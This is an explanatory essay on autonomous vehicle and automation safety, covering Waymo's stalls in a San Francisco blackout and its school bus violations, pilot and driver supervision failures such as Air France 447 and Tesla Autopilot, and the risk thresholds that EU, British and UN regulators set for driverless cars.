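On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Drivers in California must treat a dark signal as a stop sign. Waymo had programmed its cars to do the same, but they sometimes asked a remote worker for confirmation before proceeding. These requests were normally rare enough for staff to answer quickly, but during the power cut many cars sent them at once, creating a backlog. Cars stood still in the street while traffic built up behind them. Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next day.

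A small overload can cause long delays. If remote workers can answer 20 requests a minute and the cars send 25, the queue grows by five a minute. After an hour it contains 300 requests, and the next one will wait 15 minutes. Each request might be reasonable, but all the cars depend on the same workers, so this is a common-cause failure.

Waymo published its own account three days later. It said its cars had successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that it had adopted the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. It promised an update that would give cars information about power cuts so they could proceed more decisively. The cars therefore handled most dark signals correctly, but that did little to help the people stuck behind cars that did not.

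The company had reason to expect something like this. In their 2024 paper on redefining safety, Koopman and Widen described an earlier case in which a concert crowd overloaded the mobile network and stranded a group of robotaxis on a street that was not part of the event. They asked what would happen if an earthquake or other disaster disrupted communications or cut power to traffic signals.

Stalled cars also cause harm that crash rates leave out. A car that stops whenever it is unsure reduces its own risk of a collision, but it may block an ambulance. According to Koopman and Widen, none of the 74 incidents that San Francisco's fire department reported had definitely led to an injury, but they delayed and distracted crews. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports similar problems in Austin, where driverless cars have blocked traffic and ignored police officers. Travis Pickford, assistant chief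 of the school district's police, told the paper that the last thing he would want after an incident at a school was an autonomous vehicle in the way of first responders.

### Human failures and quick corrections

Koopman and Widen acknowledge that human drivers make all of these kinds of mistakes. Passing school buses is one of the most common. On one day in the 2025–26 school year, 101,334 American school bus drivers counted 56,024 vehicles that passed them illegally. School Transportation News' *Illegal School Bus Passing Numbers Indicate Decrease, 'Still Too Many'* reports that the survey's organisers scaled this up to about 213,800 violations a day for all the country's bus drivers, or more than 38.4 million over a school year. The estimate is rough because the drivers volunteered and did the counting themselves. They also did not record how many vehicles stopped as they should.

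Without that last number, nobody can calculate how often human drivers fail per encounter with a bus, so it is hard to check Waymo's claim, reported by Education Week (2026), that its cars do better than people around school buses. The company says its cars meet thousands of school buses a week. Even if they handled 99.9% of those encounters correctly, they would pass several buses illegally every week.

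The figures from Austin give some reason to doubt the claim. The district had issued more than 7,000 violations, so Waymo's 24 were about one in 300. If the company had 200 cars in an area with two million vehicles, and each drove eight times as far in a day as a private car, they would cover about 0.08% of the miles but receive 0.34% of the violations, roughly four times their share. The real ratio could be lower, because robotaxis work mostly in the city, where the district's buses run. Most of the 24 violations also happened before the correction was complete.

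Pickford told FOX 7 Austin that about 98% of the drivers who received a violation in the first semester did not receive a second, while Waymo kept receiving them. This comparison is unfair in one respect, because it treats the whole fleet as one driver. The fleet's two million miles a week is about what 9,000 Americans drive, at an average of 31 miles a day each, and a group that large would also receive some repeat violations. But a person who gets a ticket usually becomes more careful straight away, while a fleet changes only when its engineers succeed in changing the software.

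A successful software update can correct thousands of cars at once, whereas a ticket corrects at most one driver. Waymo took 56 days from its first known incident to install new software in every affected car. The national estimate of illegal passes by human drivers fell from 45.2 million to 38.4 million over two school years, during a period when several states had raised penalties or allowed camera evidence. An update that removed most of the fault in two months, but not all of it, would still compare well with that decline.

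A company can also protect the public while its engineers are still looking for a cause. Waymo (2026) told NHTSA in its recall report that it restricted freeway driving after finding that its cars could enter freeway construction zones. It began installing new software on 16 June and started to return to freeways on 25 June. Austin's school district had asked for this kind of restriction but did not get it. Restricting driving is closer to what a careful driver would do after discovering a weakness.

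A rule that took a whole fleet off the road after any serious mistake would be much harder to justify, because people would still need to travel. If a regulator had grounded Waymo's cars for eight weeks for illegally passing school buses, human drivers would have covered the missing 16 million miles. Assuming Waymo's cars cause 80% fewer deaths than average human drivers, this would have caused about 0.14 extra deaths at the 2025 national rate, or a one in seven chance of a death. The illegal passes were probably far less dangerous. NHTSA counts 36 children killed by other vehicles near school buses from 2014 to 2023, fewer than four a year. With roughly 40 million illegal passes a year, that is less than one death per 10 million passes. At that rate, 50 passes by robotaxis would carry about a one in 200,000 chance of killing a child.

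These figures are crude, and a car with an unknown fault may be more dangerous per pass than a human driver, but it would have to be tens of thousands of times more dangerous to reverse the result. The calculation is not an argument against a narrower measure, such as keeping the cars away from bus routes for a few hours a day. That would have restricted the service only slightly, and it would have protected the children whose parents had no say in whether Waymo came to Austin. Koopman and Widen's argument is most convincing when it supports measures like this and compensation for anyone injured by the cars' careless driving.

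## The view that a fallible system is acceptable under human supervision

Most automation in use today has a human supervisor who can intervene, unlike the Waymo cars that drove past stopped school buses with nobody at the wheel. Airline pilots supervise their autopilots, and drivers are supposed to supervise Level 2 driver assistance. On this view, a system is acceptable even if it makes dangerous mistakes fairly often, provided that an attentive person catches nearly all of them before they cause harm. The view implies that regulators should judge the machine and the person together.

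An automated system and its human supervisor have different weaknesses. A pilot gets tired and bored in a way that an autopilot holding an altitude for ten hours does not, but can improvise when a fault occurs that the autopilot's designers did not foresee and to which it may have no response. Supervision also makes safety easier to demonstrate. If a person corrects 99 of every 100 dangerous failures, a manufacturer that wants no more than one accident in 10 million hours only has to show that its system fails dangerously no more than once in 100,000 hours.

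### How often pilots correct malfunctions

*Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013) provides good evidence about ordinary flights. The working group included members from the FAA, manufacturers, airlines and a pilots' union. Part of its data came from safety audits in which trained observers sit in the cockpit on routine flights. Crews dealt with an aircraft malfunction on 20% of these flights and bad weather on almost 60%. Only one flight in ten went as the crew had originally entered it into the flight computer.

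The Air Line Pilots Association, a union with an interest in keeping two pilots in every cockpit, cites the 20% figure as evidence that technology cannot replace pilots. But the figure covers malfunctions of any equipment, not just the autopilot, and most would not have caused a crash even if the crew had done nothing. If the same share applied to the 38.7 million flights IATA counted in 2025, crews managed malfunctions on about 7.7 million of them. Even if only one in 10,000 of those flights would have crashed without a pilot's help, pilots would have prevented about 770 crashes in a year with eight fatal accidents.

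Individual cases show more clearly what pilots contribute. In 2005, the software of a Boeing 777 near Perth, Australia, used readings from an accelerometer already known to be faulty, and the aircraft pitched up sharply. The crew had no checklist for this, but they regained control and landed safely. When birds disabled both engines of US Airways Flight 1549 in 2009, the captain chose to land on the Hudson River. The aircraft's automatic stall protection also helped.

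### Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation"

The classic objection is that automation makes people worse at the job it leaves them. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote mainly about the operators of industrial plants, but also used examples from aircraft. She observed that designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then leave people to do whatever the designers could not work out how to automate. People are usually left to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

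Taking over requires skill, and skills fade without practice. An experienced operator who has spent years watching a machine may handle the controls like a beginner. Yet the machine is probably in an unusual state when a person has to take over, so the job requires more skill than usual. The operator also needs to know what the process has been doing. In the plants Bainbridge described, people who controlled the process by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but someone who must take over suddenly has no time for that.

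Monitoring an automatic system is also difficult. Bainbridge cited experiments from around 1950 in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. An alarm can replace constant watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Automation can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. She therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. She also wanted operators to practise on simulators or spend part of each shift controlling the process by hand. Her final irony was that the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get so little practice at work.

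Airlines followed much of this advice, and flying became safer as cockpits became more automated. The working group reports that the fatality rate of US commercial aviation fell by 83% in roughly the decade to 2007, and it credits training and procedures as well as technology. Bainbridge's argument therefore gives a reason to expect less benefit from better automation than the machine's reliability alone suggests, but it does not show that accidents must increase.

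### The supervision formula

A simple formula shows how large this effect could be:

accident rate = system failure rate × chance that the person misses the failure

A failure here means an error that would cause an accident if nobody intervened. A person can miss it by not noticing, noticing too late or responding wrongly. The formula leaves out accidents that people cause by intervening when nothing is wrong. All the numbers in the table are invented.

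| System and supervisor | Dangerous failures per million hours | Share the person misses | Accidents per million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original system, alert supervisor | 1,000 | 1% | 10 |
| Ten times better, equally alert | 100 | 1% | 1 |
| Ten times better, less alert | 100 | 5% | 5 |
| Ten times better, much less alert | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| Ten times better, rarely watching | 100 | 20% | 20 |
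| 200 times better, asleep | 5 | 100% | 5 |

Making the system fail a tenth as often would cut accidents to a tenth only if the supervisor stayed as attentive. If the supervisor began to miss 5% of failures instead of 1%, accidents would halve. At 10% the improvement would disappear, and at 20% there would be twice as many accidents as before. Such a loss of attention is plausible because failures would be so rare. Someone who drove for an hour a day would see the original system fail about once in three years, but the improved one once in 27 years.

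The last row shows when this problem ends. Once the system alone fails less often than the original pair had accidents, inattention can no longer make things worse than before, even if the person misses every failure. The most troublesome systems are reliable enough that people stop watching them, but not reliable enough to run unsupervised.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French accident investigation agency BEA, describes a failure that the pilots noticed immediately but did not correct.

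Ice crystals had probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. At 2:10 am the autopilot disconnected because the speed readings no longer agreed, and the flight controls switched to a mode without the usual protection against a stall, in which the wings no longer produce enough lift. The captain was on a rest break. The two copilots recognised that they had lost their speed readings, but neither called for the procedure for that fault, which is to set a suitable nose angle and engine thrust. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up sharply, and in less than a minute the aircraft stalled.

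A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither copilot mentioned it. The warning's design made matters worse because it could fall silent in a deep stall. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers treated the readings that triggered the warning as invalid. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft hit the sea less than three minutes later, with its engines working normally.

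The speed readings had been wrong for no more than about a minute. The copilots had never practised manual flying at high altitude, or the procedure for unreliable speed readings there. They had to do both for the first time at night, in turbulence, after being surprised. This is very close to what Bainbridge had predicted.

The accident also exposed a mistaken assumption about the human supervisors. The safety analysis had classified the loss of speed readings as major rather than catastrophic because it expected crews to keep control and quickly find the right procedure. According to the BEA, surprise can leave a crew unable to do either. Having two pilots helped less than it would have if their errors were independent, because the same confusion affected both. Other crews had lost their speed readings in cruise and flown on safely, but they had repeatedly failed to apply the procedure,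 and the industry had not acted on that evidence.

On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter, finding them "solely and entirely responsible" (AFP, *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash*, 2026). It fined each the maximum of €225,000. Airways' *Air France, Airbus Found Guilty in AF447 Crash* adds that the court thought the companies could have prevented the accident by dealing sooner with known risks, including icing of the probes and inadequate pilot training. Airbus (2026) announced an appeal and noted that prosecutors had argued against a conviction. In its ruling, the court treated a supervisor's failure as something that manufacturers and airlines should foresee.

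Similar weaknesses appear in other accidents. More than 60% of the accident reports that the FAA's working group reviewed identified an error in manual handling, and more than half found that pilots were "out of the control loop" and unprepared to take over. In about a quarter, pilots had been overconfident in the automation. These percentages show what tends to go wrong when supervision fails, but not how often it fails, because a review of accidents leaves out the flights on which it worked.

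Pilots get little practice at flying by hand on normal flights. The FAA estimates that automation is in use for 90% of flight time, according to *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards*, an audit by the US transport department's inspector general. The working group's data on abandoned landings suggest that pilots have trouble with a manoeuvre they seldom perform. Crews broke off only 3% of the approaches on which the aircraft was not properly stabilised, and in 98% of those abandoned landings they exceeded some limit or target, such as the maximum speed for the flaps. Pilots told the group that the manoeuvre was difficult as well as rare, so lack of practice may not be the only cause.

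### Flying with one pilot at the controls

Manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone during cruise while the other sleeps. Airlines could then operate some long flights with two pilots instead of three or four. European rules require two pilots at the controls of every jet airliner, and EASA would allow the change only if it were at least as safe as the current arrangement.

The agency commissioned a study that included experiments in A320 and A350 simulators. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, concluded that nobody could currently demonstrate an equivalent level of safety. Pilots in the simulators spent up to two and a half hours alone at the controls and reported being bored throughout.

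One problem with a pilot flying alone is that no colleague is there to check their decisions. Rutten and colleagues found no technology that could replace this check in every situation. In one simulated medical emergency, a pilot flying alone chose the wrong airport for a diversion and corrected the mistake only after the other pilot came back. A colleague also notices when a pilot falls ill. In an earlier simulation this took an average of 90 seconds, and the sensors Rutten and colleagues examined could not yet do as well, especially when a pilot was only partly incapacitated.

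The sleeping pilot is also a poor backup in an emergency. People can remain groggy for up to 35 minutes after waking, eight times as long as the Air France emergency lasted. The researchers tested a rule that kept the woken pilot out of decisions for 15 minutes, but most participants struggled to follow it. The lone pilot also cannot leave the seat to use the toilet.

The study does not prove that one-pilot cruising would be unsafe. Crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not one pilot had been resting, although in that test the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began. Manufacturers had also not given the researchers details of the systems they planned to add. EASA responded by focusing on new cockpit technology for two-pilot flights. The agency may reconsider one-pilot cruising if equipment that monitors pilots' alertness and reduces their workload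 proves useful on those flights. This order is sensible because the second pilot remains available while engineers discover how the new equipment fails.

The FAA recently became stricter about smaller jets too. In September 2026 it withdrew a 40-year-old exemption that let a single pilot fly certain Cessna Citations. The change affects about 1,250 aircraft, according to *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500* (Comoglio, 2026). The agency cited safety concerns and "widespread noncompliance" with the exemption's conditions, according to *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization* (Godlewski, 2026). Conditions on who may supervise an aircraft offer little protection if pilots do not follow them.

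### Tesla's Autopilot

Drivers face the same task with far less preparation. NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system, in 2021 because Teslas using it had hit stationary emergency vehicles, and closed it in 2024. *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 956 crashes in which Autopilot was initially alleged to have been in use. Many were another driver's fault, unrelated to Autopilot or impossible to classify. But in 211 of them, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle, object or person in its path, and 14 people died in those crashes.

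For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could work out how long an attentive driver could have seen the danger. In 59 it was visible for at least five seconds, and in 19 of these for more than ten. At 65 miles per hour, a car covers about 145 metres in five seconds. A driver who takes a second and a half to react can usually stop from that speed on a dry road in little more than 100 metres. Yet in 82% of the 135 incidents with suitable records, drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

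These drivers had satisfied Tesla's checks on their attention. NHTSA called Tesla an industry outlier for combining weak checks with a system that drivers could use in many kinds of places. When a driver tried to adjust the steering, Autopilot resisted and then switched its steering off, whereas other makers' systems let the driver help and then resumed steering. NHTSA also thought the name "Autopilot" encouraged people to trust the system too much.

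The investigation is strong evidence that some drivers stopped supervising, but it does not show whether Autopilot made crashes more frequent overall. NHTSA studied crashes, so its data exclude cases where a driver intervened in time to prevent one. It also could not calculate a reliable crash rate, because the automatic reports Tesla received were mostly of crashes severe enough to set off airbags or similar devices, and only 18% of crashes in police reports set off an airbag.

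In December 2023 Tesla recalled more than two million cars to strengthen the checks on driver attention. The update made warnings more prominent. According to Teslarati's *Tesla Autopilot investigation closed, recall query opened*, it could also eventually suspend the steering feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. When NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024, it opened another into whether the update was adequate.

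### Tesla's newer supervised system

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) also drives on city streets, stops at traffic lights and makes turns, but is still a Level 2 system. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation into about 2.9 million cars after reports that the system had broken traffic laws, for example by driving through red lights or into oncoming lanes. The agency also set out to examine whether drivers had enough warning and time to intervene.

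In March 2026 the agency expanded an older investigation into crashes in sun glare, fog and airborne dust. In the crashes it had reviewed, the system warned drivers that its cameras were impaired only immediately before impact, or not at all. This goes against Bainbridge's advice that automatic systems should fail obviously.

In a less serious case, the person and the machine missed the same fault. Tesla's Actually Smart Summon moves a car through a car park while its owner supervises with a phone. In two crashes that NHTSA examined, the system did not detect that snow had covered the front cameras, and the car hit a parked vehicle. The blocked picture was visible in the app, but neither owner stopped the car. The agency closed its investigation in April 2026 because the crashes caused only minor damage and no injuries, according to Movemnt's *NHTSA drops investigation into Tesla's Actually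 Smart Summon autonomy*.

Tesla publishes much more favourable figures. In late 2025 it reported roughly 5 million miles between major collisions with Full Self-Driving (Supervised), compared with about 0.7 million for the average American driver. That average includes many older cars without automatic braking, so the comparison favours Tesla. The figure also measures the system and its drivers together. If drivers prevented 99 of every 100 major collisions, the system alone would have one every 50,000 miles. A good record under supervision is therefore a reason to keep drivers supervising until Tesla also shows how often they needed to intervene.

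### Does driver assistance reduce crashes?

In July 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by US insurers, and an affiliated institute published studies of Nissan and BMW models, based on insurance claims and police reports. The institutes found little evidence that systems which steer and control speed together prevent crashes beyond those that simpler safety features already prevent. Some cars with the systems did crash less often, but the difference also appeared on slower roads, where drivers seldom use them, so something else about those cars may have been responsible.

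This result is consistent with the row of the table in which inattention cancels out the benefit of a better machine. The systems may also have a real benefit that is hard to detect, because drivers mostly use them on motorways, which have few crashes per mile.

Other IIHS research supports the concern about attention. In one study, 14 people drove about 12,000 miles with Autopilot and received 3,858 warnings to pay attention, or about one every three miles. Over several weeks they responded faster, so fewer warnings escalated, but they also triggered more warnings. They seem to have learned how to keep warnings from escalating while doing other things. In March 2024 IIHS rated the safeguards on 14 driver assistance systems and found 11 poor, two marginal, one acceptable and none good.

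Automatic emergency braking has a much better record. By the institute's estimates, it cuts rear-end crashes by about half. The person drives and the system monitors for mistakes. This arrangement suits both better because the driver stays involved, and the system can run for months between emergencies without the lapses in attention that boredom causes in people. People's failure to supervise automation is therefore not a reason to reject systems that monitor drivers.

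### Minutes in the air, seconds on the road

Pilots train for particular aircraft, rehearse failures in simulators and must pass regular tests and medical checks. A driver can buy a car with a new assistance system and use it the same day. Pilots also work in pairs, with alarms and written procedures, and air traffic controllers normally keep other aircraft miles away.

Whether human supervision is enough depends most on how much time people have to respond. Bainbridge argued that people can deal with a fault if the process can safely continue for several minutes while they work out what is happening. Thorough practice of fixed responses may be enough for somewhat faster failures. If a failure leaves only a few seconds, the response has to be automatic. She concluded that engineers should not build the system if they cannot make that response reliable and the consequences of failure would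 be unacceptable.

If an airliner's autopilot disconnects in cruise, the pilots usually have minutes to respond, because a well-trimmed aircraft tends to keep flying and is several miles above the ground. Air France 447 shows that even minutes can be too few when a crew responds wrongly. Aviation already applies Bainbridge's stricter rule to automatic landing in fog, when the aircraft is close to the ground. Human supervision failed on the 737 MAX because its designers assumed that pilots would respond much faster than some of them could.

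A car at 70 miles per hour travels 31 metres a second and may have less than a metre between its side and the lane marking. NHTSA identified 55 crashes in which the driver had apparently switched off Autopilot's steering by accident while the speed control stayed on. In 43 of them, the crash came less than five seconds later. That might be enough time for a driver who is watching the road with both hands on the wheel, but not for one who has to look up from a phone and work out what the car is doing.

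Carmakers can reduce the problem by using cameras to check where the driver is looking and by blocking the system on roads it cannot handle. They can also give the driver more time to take over. International rules for Level 3 systems generally require the car to keep driving for at least ten seconds after it signals the driver to do so, but this helps only if the car detects that the driver is needed. If the car gives no warning, a safety case for driver assistance should not assume that drivers catch failures as reliably as airline crews do.

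### What remote staff can do for driverless cars

Driverless cars also get help from people. Waymo's remote assistants see the car's camera images and respond to its requests for information, such as whether a road is closed or which way to go around an obstruction. They can suggest a route, but the car still controls its steering and brakes. Other staff talk to passengers and emergency services or send someone to move a stranded car.

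Remote assistance is useful when a car has stopped safely and can wait, but it cannot prevent most collisions. Video takes a fraction of a second to reach the assistant, who then needs time to understand an unfamiliar scene. If this took three seconds in total, a car at 30 miles per hour would have travelled 40 metres. The car's software must also detect that help is needed. If it mistakes a flooded road for a dry one, nothing triggers a request. For sudden dangers and undetected errors, the chance that a remote assistant misses the failure is therefore close to 100%, so the car has to be safe enough without one.

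Waymo has too few assistants to supervise its cars the way a driver does. In early 2026 it told a US senator that about 70 were on duty at any time for a fleet of roughly 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Watching every car continuously would take 3,000 assistants, but answering requests for help takes far fewer. If each car asked for help once an hour and each request took 30 seconds, about 25 assistants would be busy on average, so 70 would normally be plenty.

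Such a small team works only if few cars need help at once, which was not the case during San Francisco's power cut. Assistants can also make mistakes, as one did in the school bus incident of January 2026. To keep these rare, companies need to train assistants, test them and record their errors, much as airlines do with pilots. Companies also need to program the car to stay put when an assistant's answer conflicts with what the car's sensors detect.

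## Which thresholds regulators and companies use for driverless cars

Remote staff cannot prevent most collisions, so someone has to decide when a driverless car is safe enough to drive without their help. In the European Union and Britain, a public authority decides before the car enters service. In most of the United States, the company decides, and the government can step in afterwards. Of the three, only the EU gives a number for the acceptable risk of death, and that number is not binding.

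### Four principles for accepting risk

Manufacturers often start from ISO 21448, an international standard for hazards that arise when nothing in the car is broken, such as when a camera misclassifies a shadow as an obstacle. The manufacturer has to set and justify an acceptance criterion, which is a limit on the remaining risk. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) lists four principles that the standard offers for this purpose.

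A hypothetical example shows how much the choice of threshold matters. In a city of a million people, driverless cars are about to replace human drivers for a billion miles of driving a year. Human drivers would cause 15 deaths over that distance, and driverless cars would cause 12.

| Principle | What the cars are compared with | Deaths allowed per year | Result for the new cars |
|---|---|---|---|
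| Positive risk balance | The human driving they replace | Fewer than 15 | Pass |
| At least as good as existing systems | A rival's robotaxis, which would cause 8 deaths | 8 | Fail |
| No noticeable addition to natural mortality | The death rate of healthy children | 10 | Fail |
| As low as reasonably practicable | The cost of further safety measures | No fixed number | Fail until the company adds an affordable sensor |

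Engineers use a principle from the railways called GAMAB, after its French name, which requires a new system to be at least as good as existing ones. In a city with no robotaxis, the first ones would be compared with human-driven taxis and might pass. Once a rival runs a safer service, a newcomer has to match it, so the standard rises as the technology improves.

The third principle, minimum endogenous mortality, starts from the natural death rate of the age group least likely to die. The usual version puts this at two deaths a year per 10,000 people and lets one technology add a twentieth of it:

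1/20 × 2/10,000 = 1/100,000 per person per year

This limit would allow 10 deaths a year in a city of a million. It doesn't account for the risk of the human driving that the technology replaces, so cars that would save three lives a year can fail it. Human driving would fail it too, since about 11 people per 100,000 died on US roads in 2025, roughly ten times the limit.

Under a principle from British safety law, companies must reduce risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means adding safety measures until the next one would cost grossly more than it is worth. Suppose a sensor costing $3 million a year would prevent three of the 12 deaths. The company would have to fit it, since US transport officials value preventing one death at more than $13 million. If the sensor cost $300 million a year, the company could probably refuse. Under this principle, unlike the others, a company must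 make improvements even to a car that is already safer than the alternatives.

The same car can therefore pass under one principle and fail under another, and ISO 21448 largely leaves the choice to the manufacturer. The standard also permits principles not on the list. The only unlisted one Betschinske and colleagues know of is "effectively no fleet incidents", which resembles aviation's rule that a catastrophic failure should not be expected in the life of an aircraft type.

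An example in the standard shows how to derive a numerical limit from a principle. Automatic emergency braking sometimes brakes for no reason, and the car behind may hit the braking car. The example allows this false braking no more often than human drivers have rear-end collisions. If cars in a country travel 100 billion miles a year and have 50,000 such collisions, the limit would be one false braking per 2 million miles. A safety factor of two would lower the limit to one per 4 million miles.

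Betschinske and colleagues interpret this as a positive risk balance, because the system must not cause more collisions than it could prevent. They point out that the limit is strict because false braking does not always cause a collision, but also lenient because emergency braking cannot prevent every rear-end collision.

### The EU's one death per ten million hours

To sell a driverless vehicle in the EU, a manufacturer needs type approval, where a national authority approves the design before customers can register the vehicle. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the conditions for the automated driving system. It defines unreasonable risk as a higher overall risk to occupants and other road users than a manually driven vehicle would pose in comparable services and situations. This is close to a positive risk balance, but it also accepts a car that is exactly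 as dangerous as a human driver.

Manufacturers choose their own acceptance criteria, taking into account accident data, the performance of careful and competent drivers, and the state of the technology. A footnote suggests 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours, based on European accident data for cars, trucks, buses and coaches. Manufacturers may use another measure if they can show that it leads to no unreasonable risk.

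The vehicle's speed determines how strict this figure is per mile. The table compares it with the 2025 US rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, or one death every 91 million miles.

| Average speed | Miles per death at the EU figure | Deaths per 100 million miles | Share of the US rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mph | 100 million | 1.00 | 91% |
| 30 mph | 300 million | 0.33 | 30% |
| 60 mph | 600 million | 0.17 | 15% |

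At 30 miles per hour, the figure is lower than the 2025 death rate in Rhode Island, which was the safest US state that year at 0.47. But a slow shuttle could meet it while killing almost as many people per mile as American drivers do. The figure is also less demanding when compared with European roads, most of which are safer than American ones.

The figure happens to match aviation's original budget for all system failures combined, but that budget is a limit on severe accidents, each of which can kill hundreds of people. The footnote also does not specify whether a manufacturer should count deaths that another driver caused.

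The regulation does not rely on averages alone. It lists situations in which the car must avoid a collision, and the required performance follows from the physics of braking. When another vehicle cuts in, the car must avoid hitting it if the time left before a collision is at least:

closing speed ÷ (2 × braking rate) + reaction time + half the time the brakes take to reach full force

For an ordinary car, the regulation assumes braking of 6 metres per second squared, a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and 0.3 seconds for the brakes to reach full force. At a closing speed of 60 kilometres an hour (16.7 metres a second), the limit is 1.64 seconds, or a gap of about 27 metres. A shuttle with standing passengers cannot brake as hard without throwing them over, so its limit is 3.63 seconds. The rule applies only if the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before it cut in.

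A fixed requirement can also measure the wrong thing. If a pedestrian steps out from behind an obstruction, the car must cut its speed by at least 20 kilometres an hour before impact. The Waymo car that hit a child in Santa Monica slowed from about 17 miles per hour to less than 6, a reduction of at least about 18 kilometres an hour, so it may not have met this requirement. A car that slowed from 50 kilometres an hour to 30 before hitting the child would have met it, despite doing far more harm. A separate requirement to anticipate danger from hidden pedestrians should discourage cars from approaching that fast, but it sets no numerical limit.

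Other provisions cover matters that crash rates don't measure. The car must not put its occupants' lives ahead of those of people outside, or weigh lives by personal characteristics. After a crash it must aim to stop, and it must not resume normal driving until its own checks or a human operator confirm that it is in a safe state. This rule might not have stopped the Cruise car from dragging a pedestrian, because a car that has lost track of a pedestrian could pass its own checks.

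Since 2022, the Commission has also limited manufacturers to registering 1,500 of these vehicles per type each year. If 1,500 vehicles each drove 4,000 hours a year and caused deaths at the indicative limit, they would cause 0.6 deaths a year in total. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481*, adopted in March 2026, prepares to lift the cap on registrations, starting with cars that park themselves. These cars may not exceed 30 kilometres an hour and must avoid every collision with people or obstacles in their path. The amendment left the indicative limit on deaths unchanged.

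### Britain's careful and competent driver

To pass the self-driving test in Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car must be able to travel "safely", meaning to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally", meaning with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law. The transport secretary decides whether it passes, guided by a Statement of Safety Principles. Under the Act, these principles must aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make British roads safer than they would be without the vehicles.

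The Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform, considered three standards for driverless cars: a careful and competent driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and the average driver. A careful and competent driver is safer than the average, which includes drunk and distracted drivers. According to the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), everyone who responded agreed that the vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they otherwise disagreed. The Law Commissions left the decision to ministers. When the government later proposed the careful and competent driver as the standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it.

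The department published ten draft principles in June 2026. Vehicles should, for example, obey traffic law, anticipate hazards, respond safely to emergency services and operate only within the limits of their design. They should also avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to one group of road users, the danger that concerned Koopman and Widen. When a company compares its vehicles with human drivers, it should use British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding.

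The department decided against a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. It expects British trials to be too small to produce statistically reliable results for some time, and police crash records are unreliable in some areas. Crash statistics also arrive too late to help a minister decide whether to authorise a new vehicle. The department also rejected a standard higher than "careful and competent", because nobody had defined one and it might delay vehicles that would save lives.

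Officials plan to assess how driverless cars behave. Britain's driving test agency has helped adapt the framework its examiners use for human drivers so that it can be applied to these cars. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more demanding standard for motorway systems, which would compare them with a driver good enough to enter training as a driving examiner.

The department reasons that vehicles that behave like careful drivers will be as safe as careful drivers. This is less certain for a machine than for a person. An examiner who watches a learner drive well for 40 minutes can assume the learner would also recognise a flooded road, because almost everyone would. Waymo's cars had driven well for many millions of miles before the company recalled them because they might not stop for a flooded road. A behavioural test can reject a bad driver, but it gives weaker evidence of how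 a driver would handle situations the examiners did not think to include. The Act partly makes up for this by requiring the government to assess the vehicles' actual performance every year.

The principles are not yet in force. The consultation was due to close on 9 September 2026, and the government planned to put the final statement before Parliament in 2027, according to BIBA (2026), the trade association for British insurance brokers.

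### The UN regulation

A UN forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026. The rules require automated vehicles to be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must run a safety management system that outsiders audit, show that their simulations and road tests are credible, record safety data in each vehicle and keep monitoring performance after launch.

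The regulation has not yet taken effect. The treaty procedure takes longer than the month or so that UN News expected. The United Nations (2026) received the draft on 28 July, and it will count as adopted unless enough member countries object within six months of being notified. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027 as the date the regulation takes effect.

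Countries that apply the regulation will recognise one another's approvals, so a manufacturer will not have to repeat the whole process in each one. It is therefore important that these countries agree on what a careful and competent driver would do. In May 2026 Britain proposed that manufacturers should explain how they apply this standard and allow for national differences, according to the *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations. Under the proposal, manufacturers could either assess behaviour or use a reference driver, a mathematical model of how a good driver reacts. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the forum expected to vote on the guidance in March, so the rules may take effect before the guidance does.

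An earlier UN regulation for Level 3 motorway systems uses a hypothetical reference driver who needs 0.75 seconds to start braking after perceiving a risk. If this driver could have avoided a collision, the automated system should avoid it too. The method gives a clear answer only in simple situations. *Benchmarking Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Wang and Shum, 2026) objects that such driver models handle interactions between no more than three road users, and cites studies that found the models inaccurate.

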